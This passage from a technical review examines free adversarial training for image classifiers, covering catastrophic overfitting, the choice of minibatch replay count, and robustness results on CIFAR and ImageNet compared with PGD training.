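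If length is what matters, a shorter FGSM step should work as well without any randomness. With the usual budget of 8/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried a step of 7/255, which makes perturbations about as long as those of FGSM-RS. With early stopping in every run, robust accuracy was 45.35% for the shorter step, 45.60% for FGSM-RS and 36.35% for full-step FGSM. The shorter-step attack takes its gradient at the clean image, so taking the gradient elsewhere cannot be essential either.

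The same reasoning applies to carried-over perturbations if the gradient signs on a new image are unrelated to the old perturbation. One step then moves half of the entries at −ε or +ε back to zero, and moves every entry at zero to an edge. If each minibatch gets one step, the share of zeros settles at one third, and the average squared length is two thirds of the FGSM value. A random start with a step of ε gives the same average squared length. The two methods also had similar robust accuracy in Wong and colleagues' comparison, with 42.37% for carried-over perturbations and 44.01% for random starts.

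In Free-2, under the same assumption, between a third and a half of the entries of δ are zero on the second replay, depending on how often the signs reverse between replays. Resetting δ removes these zeros. The reset experiment therefore changed both the starting point and the length of the perturbation, so it cannot show which change caused the failure.

Length explains the MNIST results less well. If the random start and the gradient sign are unrelated, the four settings that Wong and colleagues compared had average squared lengths of 50%, 63%, 44% and 67% of the FGSM value. Their respective robust accuracies were 34.58%, 26.53%, 72.92% and 86.21%. The longest perturbations gave the highest accuracy and the least variation between runs.

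The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022). Its method, N-FGSM, starts from uniform noise between −2ε and 2ε, takes a full step of ε and does not clip the result back to the budget. The perturbation's average squared length is 7/3 of the FGSM value, almost three times that of FGSM-RS. Yet training did not collapse, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 48.12%, compared with 46.08% for FGSM-RS in the same experiments. Even measured from the noisy image, where N-FGSM takes its gradient, the step is as long as an ordinary FGSM step.

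The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All accuracies are for 18-layer networks under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The length for the previous-minibatch start assumes, as above, that the signs are unrelated.

| Training perturbation | Size of each entry | Average squared length (FGSM = 1) | Robust accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero start, step ε (FGSM) | ε | 1 | 0.00% | Wong and colleagues |
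| Previous minibatch's perturbation, step ε | 0 or ε | 0.67 | 42.37% | Wong and colleagues |
| Random start, step ε | 0 to ε | 0.67 | 44.01% | Wong and colleagues |
| Random start, step 1.25ε (FGSM-RS) | ε/4 to ε | 0.79 | 46.06% | Wong and colleagues |
| Random start, step 2ε | ε | 1 | 0.00% | Wong and colleagues |
| Zero start, step 7ε/8, early stopping | 7ε/8 | 0.77 | 45.35% | Andriushchenko and Flammarion |
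| PGD-10, moved to the corners | ε | 1 | 50.64% | Andriushchenko and Flammarion |
| Noise up to 2ε, step ε, no clipping (N-FGSM) | 0 to 3ε | 2.33 | 48.12% | de Jorge and colleagues |

Neither the range of sizes nor the length of the perturbation predicts which methods work. Perturbations with every entry at the edge fail when they come from a single step but succeed when they come from ten steps. Shortening the perturbation works, but so does lengthening it with enough noise.

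De Jorge and colleagues confirmed that the noise, not the longer step, prevented collapse. Without noise, even much longer steps led to collapse. With noise up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% and a step of 1.5ε gave zero. With noise up to only ε/2, the step of 1.25ε also gave zero, so a longer step needs more noise. They suggested that strong noise keeps the loss surface smooth around each image, so a single gradient remains a good guide. Consistent with this, plots after training showed a nearly linear loss surface for N-FGSM and a distorted one for FGSM and FGSM-RS after they had collapsed.

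Noise does not guarantee stability. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes a control experiment with a noisy start, an FGSM step and no clipping to the budget. One of its three runs collapsed, but the noise went only up to ε, half of de Jorge and colleagues' default.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) returns to the idea that diversity matters, but in a different form. It compares how similar perturbations are within and between classes, and attributes collapse to the restricted directions that single-step FGSM produces. The corner experiment does not refute this claim about whole-image patterns, because perturbations can all lie at corners and still point in many directions. De Jorge and colleagues had made a related measurement by following each image's perturbation over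 several epochs. Before any collapse, perturbations from PGD-10 varied in more directions than those from FGSM or FGSM-RS, and those from N-FGSM varied in the most. But random noise adds directions by itself, so this measurement cannot show that variety prevents collapse.

Pan argues that random starts and other changes to the attack help but do not explain the failure. In Pan's account, the weights drift in directions that destroy robustness but hardly affect the training loss, so training does almost nothing to correct the drift. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% between averaged weights that were still robust and the collapsed weights, while robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its value. This account describes how a collapse proceeds, but does not explain why a random or carried-over start makes the drift less likely.

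In free training with a large m, neither the noise in the perturbations nor their shortness can be the whole explanation. Once the gradient signs settle, almost every entry of δ is at an edge of its allowed range, so the later replays train on perturbations that are nearly full length and retain little of their random start. These resemble the PGD perturbations that Andriushchenko and Flammarion moved to the corners, which also worked at full length because several gradient steps had determined the corner.

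## How many times to replay each minibatch

When total computation is fixed, replaying each minibatch more times (a larger m) means that the network trains on more late replays, whose perturbations most resemble PGD's. But it also means fewer passes over the data and more consecutive weight updates on the same images.

### What changes as m rises

Each replay after the first adds one perturbation step computed from the image itself, so the average over all m replays is (m − 1)/2 steps. The first replay, which is one weight update in every m, trains the network on perturbations made for other images. The table lists these quantities for a schedule of 200 ordinary epochs, roughly the length that Wong and colleagues give for free training on CIFAR-10.

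| Replay count m | Passes over the data | Updates using other images' perturbations | Average steps from the image itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 50 | 25% | 1.5 |
| 8 | 25 | 12.5% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 10% | 4.5 |
| 16 | 12.5 | 6.3% | 7.5 |

*Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) describes m as "more-or-less analogous" to K, the number of steps in PGD training. The analogy is loose. PGD-7 makes every weight update on a seven-step perturbation, while Free-8 reaches seven steps only on its last replay. Free training's steps are longer, though, so it needs fewer of them to cross the perturbation budget. Raising K adds computation but doesn't change the number of passes over the training data.

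Extra replays should help less as m grows, because the image gradients change little after the third replay. The share of updates that come after the third replay is one in four at m = 4, five in eight at m = 8, and seven in ten at m = 10, so going from 8 to 10 adds much less than going from 4 to 8.

### Replay without an attack

To measure how much replay alone hurts performance, Shafahi and colleagues trained networks on unperturbed images and varied only m. They used a Wide ResNet 32-10, which has 32 layers and ten times the usual number of channels, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One of their concerns was that the network would forget earlier images. At m = 8, eight times as many weight updates separate one visit to an image from the next, and if the most informative images of a class all fell in the first few minibatches, the network would go without them for most of the pass.

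Clean accuracy changed little at small values of m but fell drastically at large ones. Even at m = 16, the networks did better on clean images than networks trained with PGD-7, which had clean accuracy of 87.25% on CIFAR-10 and 59.87% on CIFAR-100. The researchers considered a small loss of clean accuracy acceptable for a large gain in robustness.

Matching PGD-7's clean accuracy is a weak test for a network that gains no robustness in exchange for lost accuracy. Ordinary training reached 95.01% on CIFAR-10, so a network at m = 16 could have had more than twice the ordinary error rate and still matched PGD-7. On CIFAR-100, where ordinary training reached 78.84%, it could have lost almost 19 points. The experiment rules out a severe loss of clean accuracy from replay, but it doesn't show how much of free training's loss comes from replay.

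Without an attack, the network gets exactly the same images on every replay. In free training, the perturbation changes between replays, which might make a repeated image slightly more useful, as a new random crop does.

### Evidence from minibatch reuse in ordinary training

Other researchers have studied the same kind of replay, but mainly to get more out of each minibatch or to spend less time loading data. Fischetti, Mandatelli and Salvagnin (2018), in *Faster SGD training by minibatch persistency*, used each minibatch once, twice or five times in a row. They conjectured that a network can slightly overfit a large minibatch without much harm, because the minibatch represents the training set well enough.

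Minibatch reuse was tested on CIFAR-10 with a reduced version of AlexNet, an early image classifier. With 32 images per minibatch, five uses gave a best accuracy of 64.45% and one use gave 63.64%, both after about 600 seconds, but the networks with more reuse began overfitting earlier. With 512 images, five uses gave clearly better accuracy and loss than one. These results are weak evidence about free training. Every network ran for 100 epochs, so five uses meant five times as many weight updates, whereas free training keeps the number of updates constant. The learning rate was also the same for every network, and if it was too low, extra updates would have helped with or without reuse.

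Choi, Passos and colleagues (2019), in *Faster Neural Network Training with Data Echoing*, criticised the lack of tuning and ran a more careful test. They tuned the learning rate and momentum separately for each method, with 50 to 100 trials per search, and counted how many newly loaded examples a network needed to reach a target accuracy. Their "batch echoing" is minibatch replay. Using each minibatch twice reduced the number of new examples needed in every task except ImageNet with ResNet-50. There, the second use contributed almost nothing, so the network needed about as many new examples as before and about twice as many updates.

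Choi and colleagues concluded that replay is worthwhile when loading data is the bottleneck, because the extra updates use hardware that would otherwise sit idle. Free training keeps the total number of updates fixed, so each replay replaces an update on a new minibatch. Choi and colleagues would not expect replay to improve accuracy on new data under that constraint, because repeated data would have to be more valuable than fresh data.

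The closest parallel to free training's schedule is an experiment in Fischetti's *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), although it used a small language model. Some runs went through a fixed set of text once, using each minibatch four times in a row, while others went through the same text in four separate epochs. Both groups made the same number of updates and used every example equally often, so only the spacing of the repetitions differed. Free-4 differs from ordinary training in the same way.

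Spacing out the repeats made a large difference when minibatches were small. With 32 text sequences per minibatch, the final loss was 4.771 for immediate reuse and 4.224 for separate epochs. With 128 sequences, it was 4.888 and 4.707. Immediate reuse was worse in all eight pairs of runs at both sizes. A model trained on fresh text throughout reached 4.207 and 4.667, so repetition did little harm when the repeats were far apart. With 512 sequences, there was no clear difference, but those runs made only 188 updates and stopped early in learning.

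Both this experiment and those of Choi and colleagues suggest that replay does less harm when minibatches are larger. This makes sense, because the gradient of a larger minibatch is closer to that of the whole training set. But minibatch sizes for text and images are not directly comparable, since each of Fischetti's sequences contained 1,024 tokens. Free training also usually makes many passes over the data, not one. The experiments are therefore better evidence that replay does harm than of how much it harms an image classifier.

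Choi and colleagues also found that replay worked better when they shuffled the repeated minibatches so that the copies were further apart. Free training cannot easily do this. Its perturbations are useful because the weights have barely changed since the last step, and spacing out the replays would make the perturbations more outdated. *Effectively Leveraging Momentum Terms in Stochastic Line Search Frameworks for Fast Optimization* (2024) tests a compromise in ordinary training, where successive minibatches share only some of their examples. With 50% overlap, each example is used in two consecutive updates, and half of each minibatch is new.

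### Free training on CIFAR-10

Shafahi and colleagues trained free networks with four values of m on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy in per cent against attacks with a budget of 8/255. CW-100 is a 100-step attack that uses the Carlini-Wagner loss, which compares the network's score for the correct class with its highest score for any wrong class.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-20, ten restarts | CW-100 | Minutes |
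|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 780 |
| Free-2 | 91.45 | 33.92 | 33.41 | 34.57 | 816 |
| Free-4 | 87.83 | 41.15 | 40.73 | 41.96 | 800 |
| Free-8 | 85.96 | 46.82 | 46.33 | 46.60 | 785 |
| Free-10 | 83.94 | 46.31 | 45.94 | 45.86 | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25 | 45.84 | 45.53 | 46.52 | 5,418 |

Training time hardly varies with m, as expected. Robust accuracy against PGD-20 rises by 7.2 points from m = 2 to m = 4 and by another 5.7 from m = 4 to m = 8, then falls by 0.5 at m = 10. Clean accuracy falls with each increase in m.

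Free-8 is about one point more accurate than PGD-7 under the PGD-20 attack but only 0.08 points more accurate under CW-100, so the results suggest that the two methods are about equally robust. On clean images, Free-8 is 1.3 points less accurate.

The researchers did the m = 8 run five times. Clean accuracy was 85.95 ± 0.14%, and robust accuracy was 46.49 ± 0.19% against PGD-20 with twenty restarts. The network in the table was therefore typical.

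The evidence that robust accuracy peaks at m = 8 is suggestive but not conclusive. If the ± figures are standard deviations and Free-10 varies as much as Free-8, two single runs would typically differ by about 0.27 points in robust accuracy by chance. The measured gaps between m = 8 and m = 10 are 0.4 to 0.7 points, depending on the attack. Clean accuracy falls by 2.0 points from m = 8 to m = 10, about ten times the difference in clean accuracy that chance would typically produce, so m = 8 is the better choice even if the two settings are equally robust.

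### Free training on CIFAR-100

For CIFAR-100, the researchers trained their own PGD networks, using Mądry and colleagues' code.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.84 | 0.00 | 811 |
| Free-2 | 69.20 | 15.37 | 816 |
| Free-4 | 65.28 | 20.64 | 767 |
| Free-6 | 64.87 | 23.68 | 791 |
| Free-8 | 62.13 | 25.88 | 780 |
| Free-10 | 59.27 | 25.15 | 776 |
| PGD-2 | 67.94 | 17.08 | 2,053 |
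| PGD-7 | 59.87 | 22.76 | 5,157 |

Robust accuracy again peaks at m = 8, which makes a real peak near that value more likely. Free-6 and Free-8 both beat PGD-7 on clean and perturbed images, with Free-8 ahead by 2.3 points on clean images and 3.1 points on perturbed ones. On their project page, Shafahi and colleagues describe this as beating conventional adversarial training "by a wide margin".

Free training's lead over PGD-7 is smaller against the Carlini-Wagner attack, as it is on CIFAR-10. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, the researchers gave CW-100 results of 24.4% for Free-8 and 23.0% for PGD-7, a lead of 1.4 points. Unlike PGD-7, PGD-2 offers about the same trade-off between clean and robust accuracy as free training. Its accuracies lie almost exactly on a straight line between those of Free-2 and Free-4, but it takes more than two and a half times as long to train.

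Stronger perturbations could account for the whole drop in clean accuracy under free training. Clean accuracy fell by 7.1 points from Free-2 to Free-8, and by 8.1 points from PGD-2 to PGD-7, even though PGD training doesn't replay minibatches. However, heavy replay also lowered accuracy in the experiments without an attack.

### Why robustness stops rising

An image that the network misclassifies without perturbation almost never counts towards robust accuracy, so lower clean accuracy tends to lower robust accuracy. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives roughly the share of correctly classified images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. On CIFAR-10 with PGD-20, this share is 37% at m = 2, 47% at m = 4, 54.5% at m = 8 and 55.2% at m = 10. On CIFAR-100, it rises from 22% at m = 2 to 41.7% at m = 8 and 42.4% at m = 10.

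The share is still rising slightly at m = 10, but robust accuracy has begun to fall. The extra perturbation steps still seem to help a little, but the network recognises fewer images even without an attack. This fits the expected trade-off, although the last increase in the share is small enough that chance could explain much of it.

A much shorter schedule also seems to hurt clean accuracy more than robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues trained a Free-8 network in 21 minutes with a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. Its clean accuracy was 78.38%, 7.6 points below that of Shafahi and colleagues' network, but its robust accuracy was almost the same, at 46.18%. The comparison is rough because Wong and colleagues used a different network and a stronger attack.

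Neither result shows whether updating the weights and the perturbation together affects overfitting. *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (Cheng, Fu and Farnia, 2024) analyses this question mathematically.

### How wide is the range of good values?

Shafahi and colleagues claim reasonable robustness over a wide range of m, from just above 2 up to 10. This is true in the sense that every network they tested in that range resisted multi-step attacks and none collapsed, which is useful in a method so close to FGSM training.

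But the number of replays, m, still makes a considerable difference. On CIFAR-10, m = 4 gives 5.7 points less robust accuracy than m = 8 and falls well short of PGD-7. On CIFAR-100, m = 8 gives robust accuracy about a quarter higher than m = 4. Free training therefore matches PGD-7 only when m is chosen well, and on CIFAR-10 it does so for only two of the four values tested.

The best value of m also depends on the purpose. Someone who cares more about clean accuracy might prefer m = 4, which is less robust than m = 8 but about two points more accurate on clean images in CIFAR-10 and three points more accurate in CIFAR-100. Only m = 10 is hard to justify, since m = 8 did better on both clean and perturbed images in both datasets.

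The best value also depends on the dataset. On ImageNet it was 4, and carrying over m = 8 from CIFAR would have lowered both clean and robust accuracy. The size of the perturbation may matter too. *DeepTrust* (2025) varies how often each minibatch is reused in adversarial training for Android malware detection, where the attacker's budget is the number of program features it may change. When the attack targeted the most sensitive features, combining very high reuse with a large budget could destabilise training. Malware features are quite unlike pixels, but the result is a reason to recheck m whenever the budget changes.

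### Tuning m and paying for the search

One NeurIPS reviewer asked how a user should tune m. The researchers replied that having a single hyperparameter was an advantage of the method, and that a coarse grid search would be enough. The user starts with an ordinarily trained network, trains a copy with each candidate value for a few epochs, and compares the results.

Using this recipe to try four replay counts, each for the equivalent of five ordinary epochs, would take 20 epochs of computation, a tenth of a 200-epoch run. However, the recipe starts from a trained network, and training one on CIFAR-10 takes 780 minutes, as long as free training itself.

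A more serious problem is that a short trial measures the benefit of replay much better than the harm. At m = 8, five epochs of computation cover less than two thirds of the training images once, whereas the harm from too few passes over the data builds up over the whole schedule. The starting network has also learned from many ordinary passes already. The search may therefore favour values of m that are too large for training from scratch. The reply included no results showing whether the search picks the best values for a full run.

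Searching with full-length runs avoids this problem but uses up much of the time that free training saves. The four free networks on CIFAR-10 took a total of 3,186 minutes, 59% of the time for one PGD-7 run. The five on CIFAR-100 took 3,930 minutes, or 76%. A laboratory that trains many networks on the same dataset may need to search only once, but for a single network on a new dataset, the search makes the saving much smaller than the sevenfold difference in training time.

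Later researchers have often reused the published values. The example command on the group's code page, *free adv train*, sets m to 8, and *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) uses the same value with 25 passes over CIFAR-10, following the original recommendation. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) also takes m = 8 from the original paper, but allows only 10 passes, to bring the training time closer to that of faster methods. With the same computation, m = 4 would have allowed 20 passes. A large m does harm mainly by leaving too few passes, so the best value for a long schedule may be too high for a short one, and the comparison may underrate free training.

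## The ImageNet results and what they measured

ImageNet was the more demanding test of free training, because adversarial training at that scale had previously taken dozens of processors. Shafahi and colleagues used one workstation with four P100 processors. They trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on minibatches of 256 images, the most the workstation allowed. They say that each run took less than 50 hours, but the one ResNet-50 run with a published time took 50 hours and 16 minutes. Training a network thus took about 200 processor-hours, compared with some 7,600 for Kannan and colleagues on the same model of processor.

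To measure robustness, the researchers ran non-targeted PGD attacks for 10, 50 and 100 steps of size 1/255, with the same perturbation budget as in training. They left out label smoothing and other common additions that improve robustness, to keep the comparison with PGD training fair.

### Targeted and non-targeted attacks

A non-targeted attack looks for any wrong answer, so it raises the loss for the correct class y. A targeted attack looks for a particular wrong answer t, chosen in advance, so it lowers the loss for that class:

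$$\text{non-targeted: } \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \qquad\qquad \text{targeted: } \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, t)$$

For the same network and perturbation budget, robust accuracy against the best possible non-targeted attack is never higher than against the best targeted one, because any successful targeted attack also makes the network wrong. The difference can be large on ImageNet, whose classes include more than a hundred dog breeds. A non-targeted attack on a photograph of a beagle only has to make the network predict a similar breed, while a targeted attack may have to make it predict a teapot.

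Non-targeted attacks are harder to resist, so researchers usually test defences against them with smaller budgets. Even a budget of 2/255 is enough to defeat weak defences, and other researchers had already used non-targeted attacks of that size to cut the accuracy of three published ImageNet defences to below 1%.

Shafahi and colleagues describe their results as competitive with those of Kannan's and Xie's groups, but the attacks differed, so the figures don't show which method is more robust. Xie and colleagues' ResNet-101 kept 35.8% accuracy against targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255, while the best free-trained ResNet-50 kept 43.4% against non-targeted attacks with a budget of 2/255. Xie's attacker had eight times the budget but a harder goal, and neither group measured which difference matters more.

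### Results at 2/255

The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks trained and attacked with a budget of 2/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.04 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Free-2 | 71.21 | 37.01 | 36.34 | 36.25 |
| Free-4 | 64.45 | 43.52 | 43.39 | 43.40 |
| Free-6 | 60.64 | 42.00 | 41.90 | 41.89 |
| Free-8 | 58.12 | 40.04 | 40.01 | 40.00 |

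Free-4 is the most robust, but its clean accuracy is 11.6 points below that of ordinary training. The paper's abstract reports 40% accuracy against PGD attacks on ImageNet but doesn't give the perturbation budget. The figure holds only at 2/255, the smallest budget tested.

On ImageNet, replaying each minibatch more than four times barely raises the ratio of robust to clean accuracy, which is 51% at m = 2, 67% at m = 4, and 69% at both m = 6 and m = 8. Clean accuracy keeps falling as m increases, so robust accuracy falls too. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was still rising clearly between m = 4 and m = 8.

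Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the best m is lower on ImageNet because the minibatches are small compared with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes and 256 images per minibatch, a given class appears once every 4.4 minibatches on average. That is about every 18 weight updates at m = 4 and every 35 at m = 8, and the network may forget the class in between. On CIFAR-100, with 128 images per minibatch, the interval at m = 8 is only about 11 updates.

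They tested this idea on CIFAR-100 by keeping m at 8 and varying the minibatch size from 16 to 128 images, scaling the learning rate in proportion. As they had predicted, larger minibatches gave better clean and robust accuracy. But larger minibatches can make replay less harmful even if the network forgets nothing, so the experiment does not show whether reduced forgetting caused the improvement.

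The number of passes over the data may be a simpler explanation. At the best setting for each dataset, the network makes a similar number of passes: 23 on ImageNet (m = 4) and about 25 on CIFAR-10 (m = 8). At m = 8 on ImageNet, it makes only about 12. Training Free-8 on ImageNet for 23 passes would test this explanation at twice the computation, but the researchers did not report such a run.

### Larger budgets

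The researchers repeated the experiment at every whole-number budget up to 7/255. Each entry below comes from a separate network, trained and attacked at the budget shown. All columns except the second give robust accuracy against PGD-100, in per cent.

| Budget | Free-4, clean | Free-2 | Free-4 | Free-6 | Free-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 64.45 | 36.25 | 43.40 | 41.89 | 40.00 |
| 3/255 | 61.97 | 27.95 | 37.10 | 35.20 | 32.91 |
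| 4/255 | 60.21 | 20.98 | 31.82 | 30.25 | 28.61 |
| 5/255 | 59.05 | 16.24 | 26.26 | 25.67 | 25.08 |
| 6/255 | 56.81 | 8.61 | 21.51 | 21.83 | 21.23 |
| 7/255 | 53.82 | 0.02 | 16.30 | 6.58 | 8.83 |

With m = 4, each extra 1/255 of budget lowers robust accuracy by five or six points. Free-4 is ahead at every budget except 6/255, where Free-6 leads by 0.3 points. Free-4's lead over Free-8 shrinks from 3.4 points at 2/255 to 0.3 at 6/255. This trend would suggest that larger budgets need more replays, but at 7/255 Free-6 and Free-8 both fall far behind Free-4.

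The Free-2 network at 7/255 classifies only about 9 of the 50,000 test images correctly under attack, yet its clean accuracy is 64.3%, slightly higher than the 63.6% at 6/255. Losing robustness while clean accuracy holds steady or rises is typical of catastrophic overfitting. The 7/255 result is hard to reconcile with Shafahi and colleagues' claim that free training consistently improves robust accuracy for budgets from 2/255 to 7/255.

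They also observe that 100 attack steps do no more damage than 50. That is true at 2/255, but longer attacks do more damage at larger budgets. Going from 10 to 100 steps lowers Free-4's accuracy by 0.1 points at 2/255 and by 5.9 points at 7/255. Step size explains part of the larger drop, because ten steps of 1/255 cannot move a pixel value across the full 14/255 range that a 7/255 budget allows. But Free-6 at 7/255 still loses accuracy between 50 and 100 steps, from 7.5% to 6.6%, so a longer attack might lower it further.

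### Comparison with two-step PGD training

The only direct comparison with PGD training on ImageNet is at a perturbation limit of 4/255. Shafahi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with PGD-2, using steps of 2/255 and otherwise the same settings as for free training. They also trained two deeper networks with free training. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The times for the deeper networks are estimates, based on the researchers' statement that these networks took about 1.7 and 2.4 times as long to train as the ResNet-50.

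| Network and training | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Free-4 | 60.21 | 32.77 | 31.82 | 3,016 |
| ResNet-101, Free-4 | 63.34 | 35.39 | 34.33 | about 5,100 |
| ResNet-152, Free-4 | 64.45 | 36.99 | 35.99 | about 7,200 |
| ResNet-50, PGD-2 | 64.13 | 37.17 | 36.32 | 10,435 |

Training the same network with PGD-2 instead of free training raises robust accuracy by 4.5 points and clean accuracy by 3.9 points, but takes 3.46 times as long. Based on the number of gradient computations, the ratio should be about 2.9, so free training saved somewhat more time than expected. On the same workstation, free training takes two days and PGD-2 takes a little over a week.

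The PGD-2 network classifies about 14% more images correctly under attack than the free-trained network, a gap of 4.5 points, and it does better on clean images too, though the paper calls its results only slightly better. Free training compared better with PGD on CIFAR-100, where Free-8 beat PGD-7 on both measures. PGD-2 is among the weakest forms of multi-step training. The researchers did not train an ImageNet network with more attack steps, so their results don't show how far free training falls short of PGD training with a stronger attack.

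Besides using a different attack, PGD-2 makes about four times as many passes over the data as Free-4, each with new random crops, which may account for some of its advantage. A PGD-2 run of about 30 epochs would use the same number of gradient computations as Free-4. Without such a run, we can't tell which method would do better with two days of training, because the PGD-2 run in this comparison trained for about five days longer.

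A later experiment suggests that the number of passes explains only part of the gap. *Fast Propagation is Better* (2023) reports free training with m = 4 on ImageNet without dividing the 90 epochs by m, so training takes four times as much computation as ordinary training. Against PGD-50, the ResNet-50 reached 48.28% at 2/255, about five points above the original result. At 4/255 it reached 33.08%, only 1.2 points above the original and still below the PGD-2 network's 36.35%, despite using about a third more gradient computations than PGD-2. At 8/255, a larger budget than any in the 2019 paper, it reached 12.92%. Small differences in accuracy between the papers mean little because their training details differ.

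### Does a larger network close the gap?

Shafahi and colleagues point out that the gap to PGD-2 shrinks to less than half a point if free training uses a ResNet-152. The free-trained ResNet-152 is 0.3 points less robust than the ResNet-50 trained with PGD-2 and 0.3 points more accurate on clean images.

Free training takes about 7,200 minutes on the ResNet-152, roughly 70% of the time PGD-2 takes on the ResNet-50, so the saving falls from 71% to about 30%. A PGD-2 run could complete about 62 of its 90 epochs in the same time, and nobody has reported how robust the network would be at that point. The larger network also needs more computation for every image it classifies after training, which can outweigh the one-time saving if the network is used heavily.

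The comparison also uses a larger network only for free training. The extra layers raised free training's clean and robust accuracy by about four points each, and earlier work found that larger networks also become more robust under PGD training. PGD-2 would therefore probably gain from a ResNet-152 too, though training would take about 25,000 minutes if the time grew in the same proportion as it did for free training. The experiment does show that free training can benefit from a larger network, and that a laboratory with three to five days of computing time could get more robustness by choosing one.

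### Stronger attacks on free-trained networks

A NeurIPS reviewer asked why the researchers had used random restarts and the Carlini-Wagner loss only on CIFAR-10. They replied that on ImageNet, Free-8 kept 40.0% accuracy against PGD-20 with ten restarts and 38.6% against an attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss. They did not state the perturbation budget, but 40.0% matches the network's result at 2/255. Restarts therefore made no difference, and the Carlini-Wagner loss lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Both attacks follow the network's gradients, so neither would be a good test for misleading gradients.

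AutoAttack is a better check because one of its four attacks uses random search instead of gradients. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EasyRobust*, ran it at 4/255 on the published free-trained ResNet-50 and measured 28.58% robust accuracy on 5,000 test images. The network's clean accuracy of 59.96% suggests it was the Free-4 network trained at 4/255, which had 31.8% accuracy against PGD-100 in 2019. If so, its accuracy is about three points lower under AutoAttack.

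*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* reports similar drops for its own free-trained ResNet-50 networks. Accuracy fell from 43.34% against PGD-50 to 40.80% against AutoAttack at 2/255, and from 25.46% to 22.40% at 4/255. The 2/255 network reproduces the original PGD-50 result almost exactly, but the 4/255 network is more than six points less accurate than the original under the same attack. Free training at 4/255 may be sensitive to details of the training schedule. Wong and colleagues also got a lower figure, 27.08%, from a shortened run with m = 3.

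Drops of this size are normal for genuinely robust networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists PGD-100 and AutoAttack results at 4/255 for four networks trained with three-step PGD. Their accuracy was 1.6 to 4.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-100. If free training had worked mainly by making gradients misleading, AutoAttack should have lowered accuracy far more than that.

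The gap between free and PGD training is wider under the stronger test. Mao and colleagues measured 34.96% accuracy under that test for a publicly available PGD-trained ResNet-50, 6.4 points higher than for the free-trained one. The PGD-trained model's clean accuracy was also four points higher.

### ImageNet robustness since 2019

A budget of 4/255 has since become the standard for ImageNet, so the 2019 results at 4/255 are the ones to compare with later work. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy against AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top ImageNet network on RobustBench has 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% clean accuracy. It is a Swin-L, a large transformer, with an extra processing step added after training. The average robust accuracy of all 30 ImageNet networks is 46.69%, and the newest dates from 2024.

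Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report the highest published figure, 71.0%, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They trained a transformer with about a billion parameters, some forty times as many as a ResNet-50, on more than a billion captioned images from the web.

| Network | Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Free training | 59.96 | 28.58 | Mao and colleagues |
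| ResNet-50 | PGD | 64.02 | 34.96 | Mao and colleagues |
| ResNet-101 | PGD-3 | 71.0 | 42.2 | Reznik and colleagues |
| Swin-L | PGD-3 | 79.7 | 62.3 | Reznik and colleagues |
| ViT-g/14 | PGD-2, then PGD-3 | 83.9 | 71.0 | Wang and colleagues |

Differences of two or three points between sources may come from the choice of test images. Reznik and colleagues used a sample of 1,000 images, while Wang and colleagues used 5,000 and report only 59.6% for what appears to be the same Swin-L.

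Part of the progress came from better training of the same type of network. The ResNet-101 in the table had 46.5% accuracy against PGD-100, compared with 34.3% for the free-trained ResNet-101 of 2019, and its clean accuracy was 7.7 points higher. The Swin-L, which is more than four times as large and had a longer training schedule, scored another 17 points higher against the same attack.

These gains took far more computation. Wang and colleagues estimate training computation from the number of images, the computation needed to run the network once and the number of attack steps. By this measure, free training of a ResNet-50 takes roughly a hundredth as much computation as training the Swin-L and less than a thousandth as much as training their own largest network. They also had to reduce computation, but did so mainly by using small images and weaker attacks for most of the training, followed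 by a short stage with full-size images and three attack steps. In a trial with a smaller transformer, using one attack step in the first stage gave the same robust accuracy against PGD-20 as using three, 52.5%.

Robust ImageNet networks still lose clean accuracy. Bunzel compared each one with an ordinary network of the same or the closest standard design and found an average loss of 8.5 points. The 2019 networks lost more, 15.8 points for Free-4 at 4/255 and 11.9 for PGD-2, and were also less robust than is now typical.

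## In what sense the training is free: the comparison with fast single-step training

Robustness is said to come free because free training computes only as many gradients as ordinary training. A laboratory that already planned to train a classifier can therefore train a robust one without computing more gradients.

The CIFAR-10 training times support the claim that free training uses the same amount of computation as ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues report that ordinary training took 780 minutes, Free-8 took 785 and PGD-7 took 5,418. The five-minute difference between ordinary training and Free-8 is within the variation between runs.

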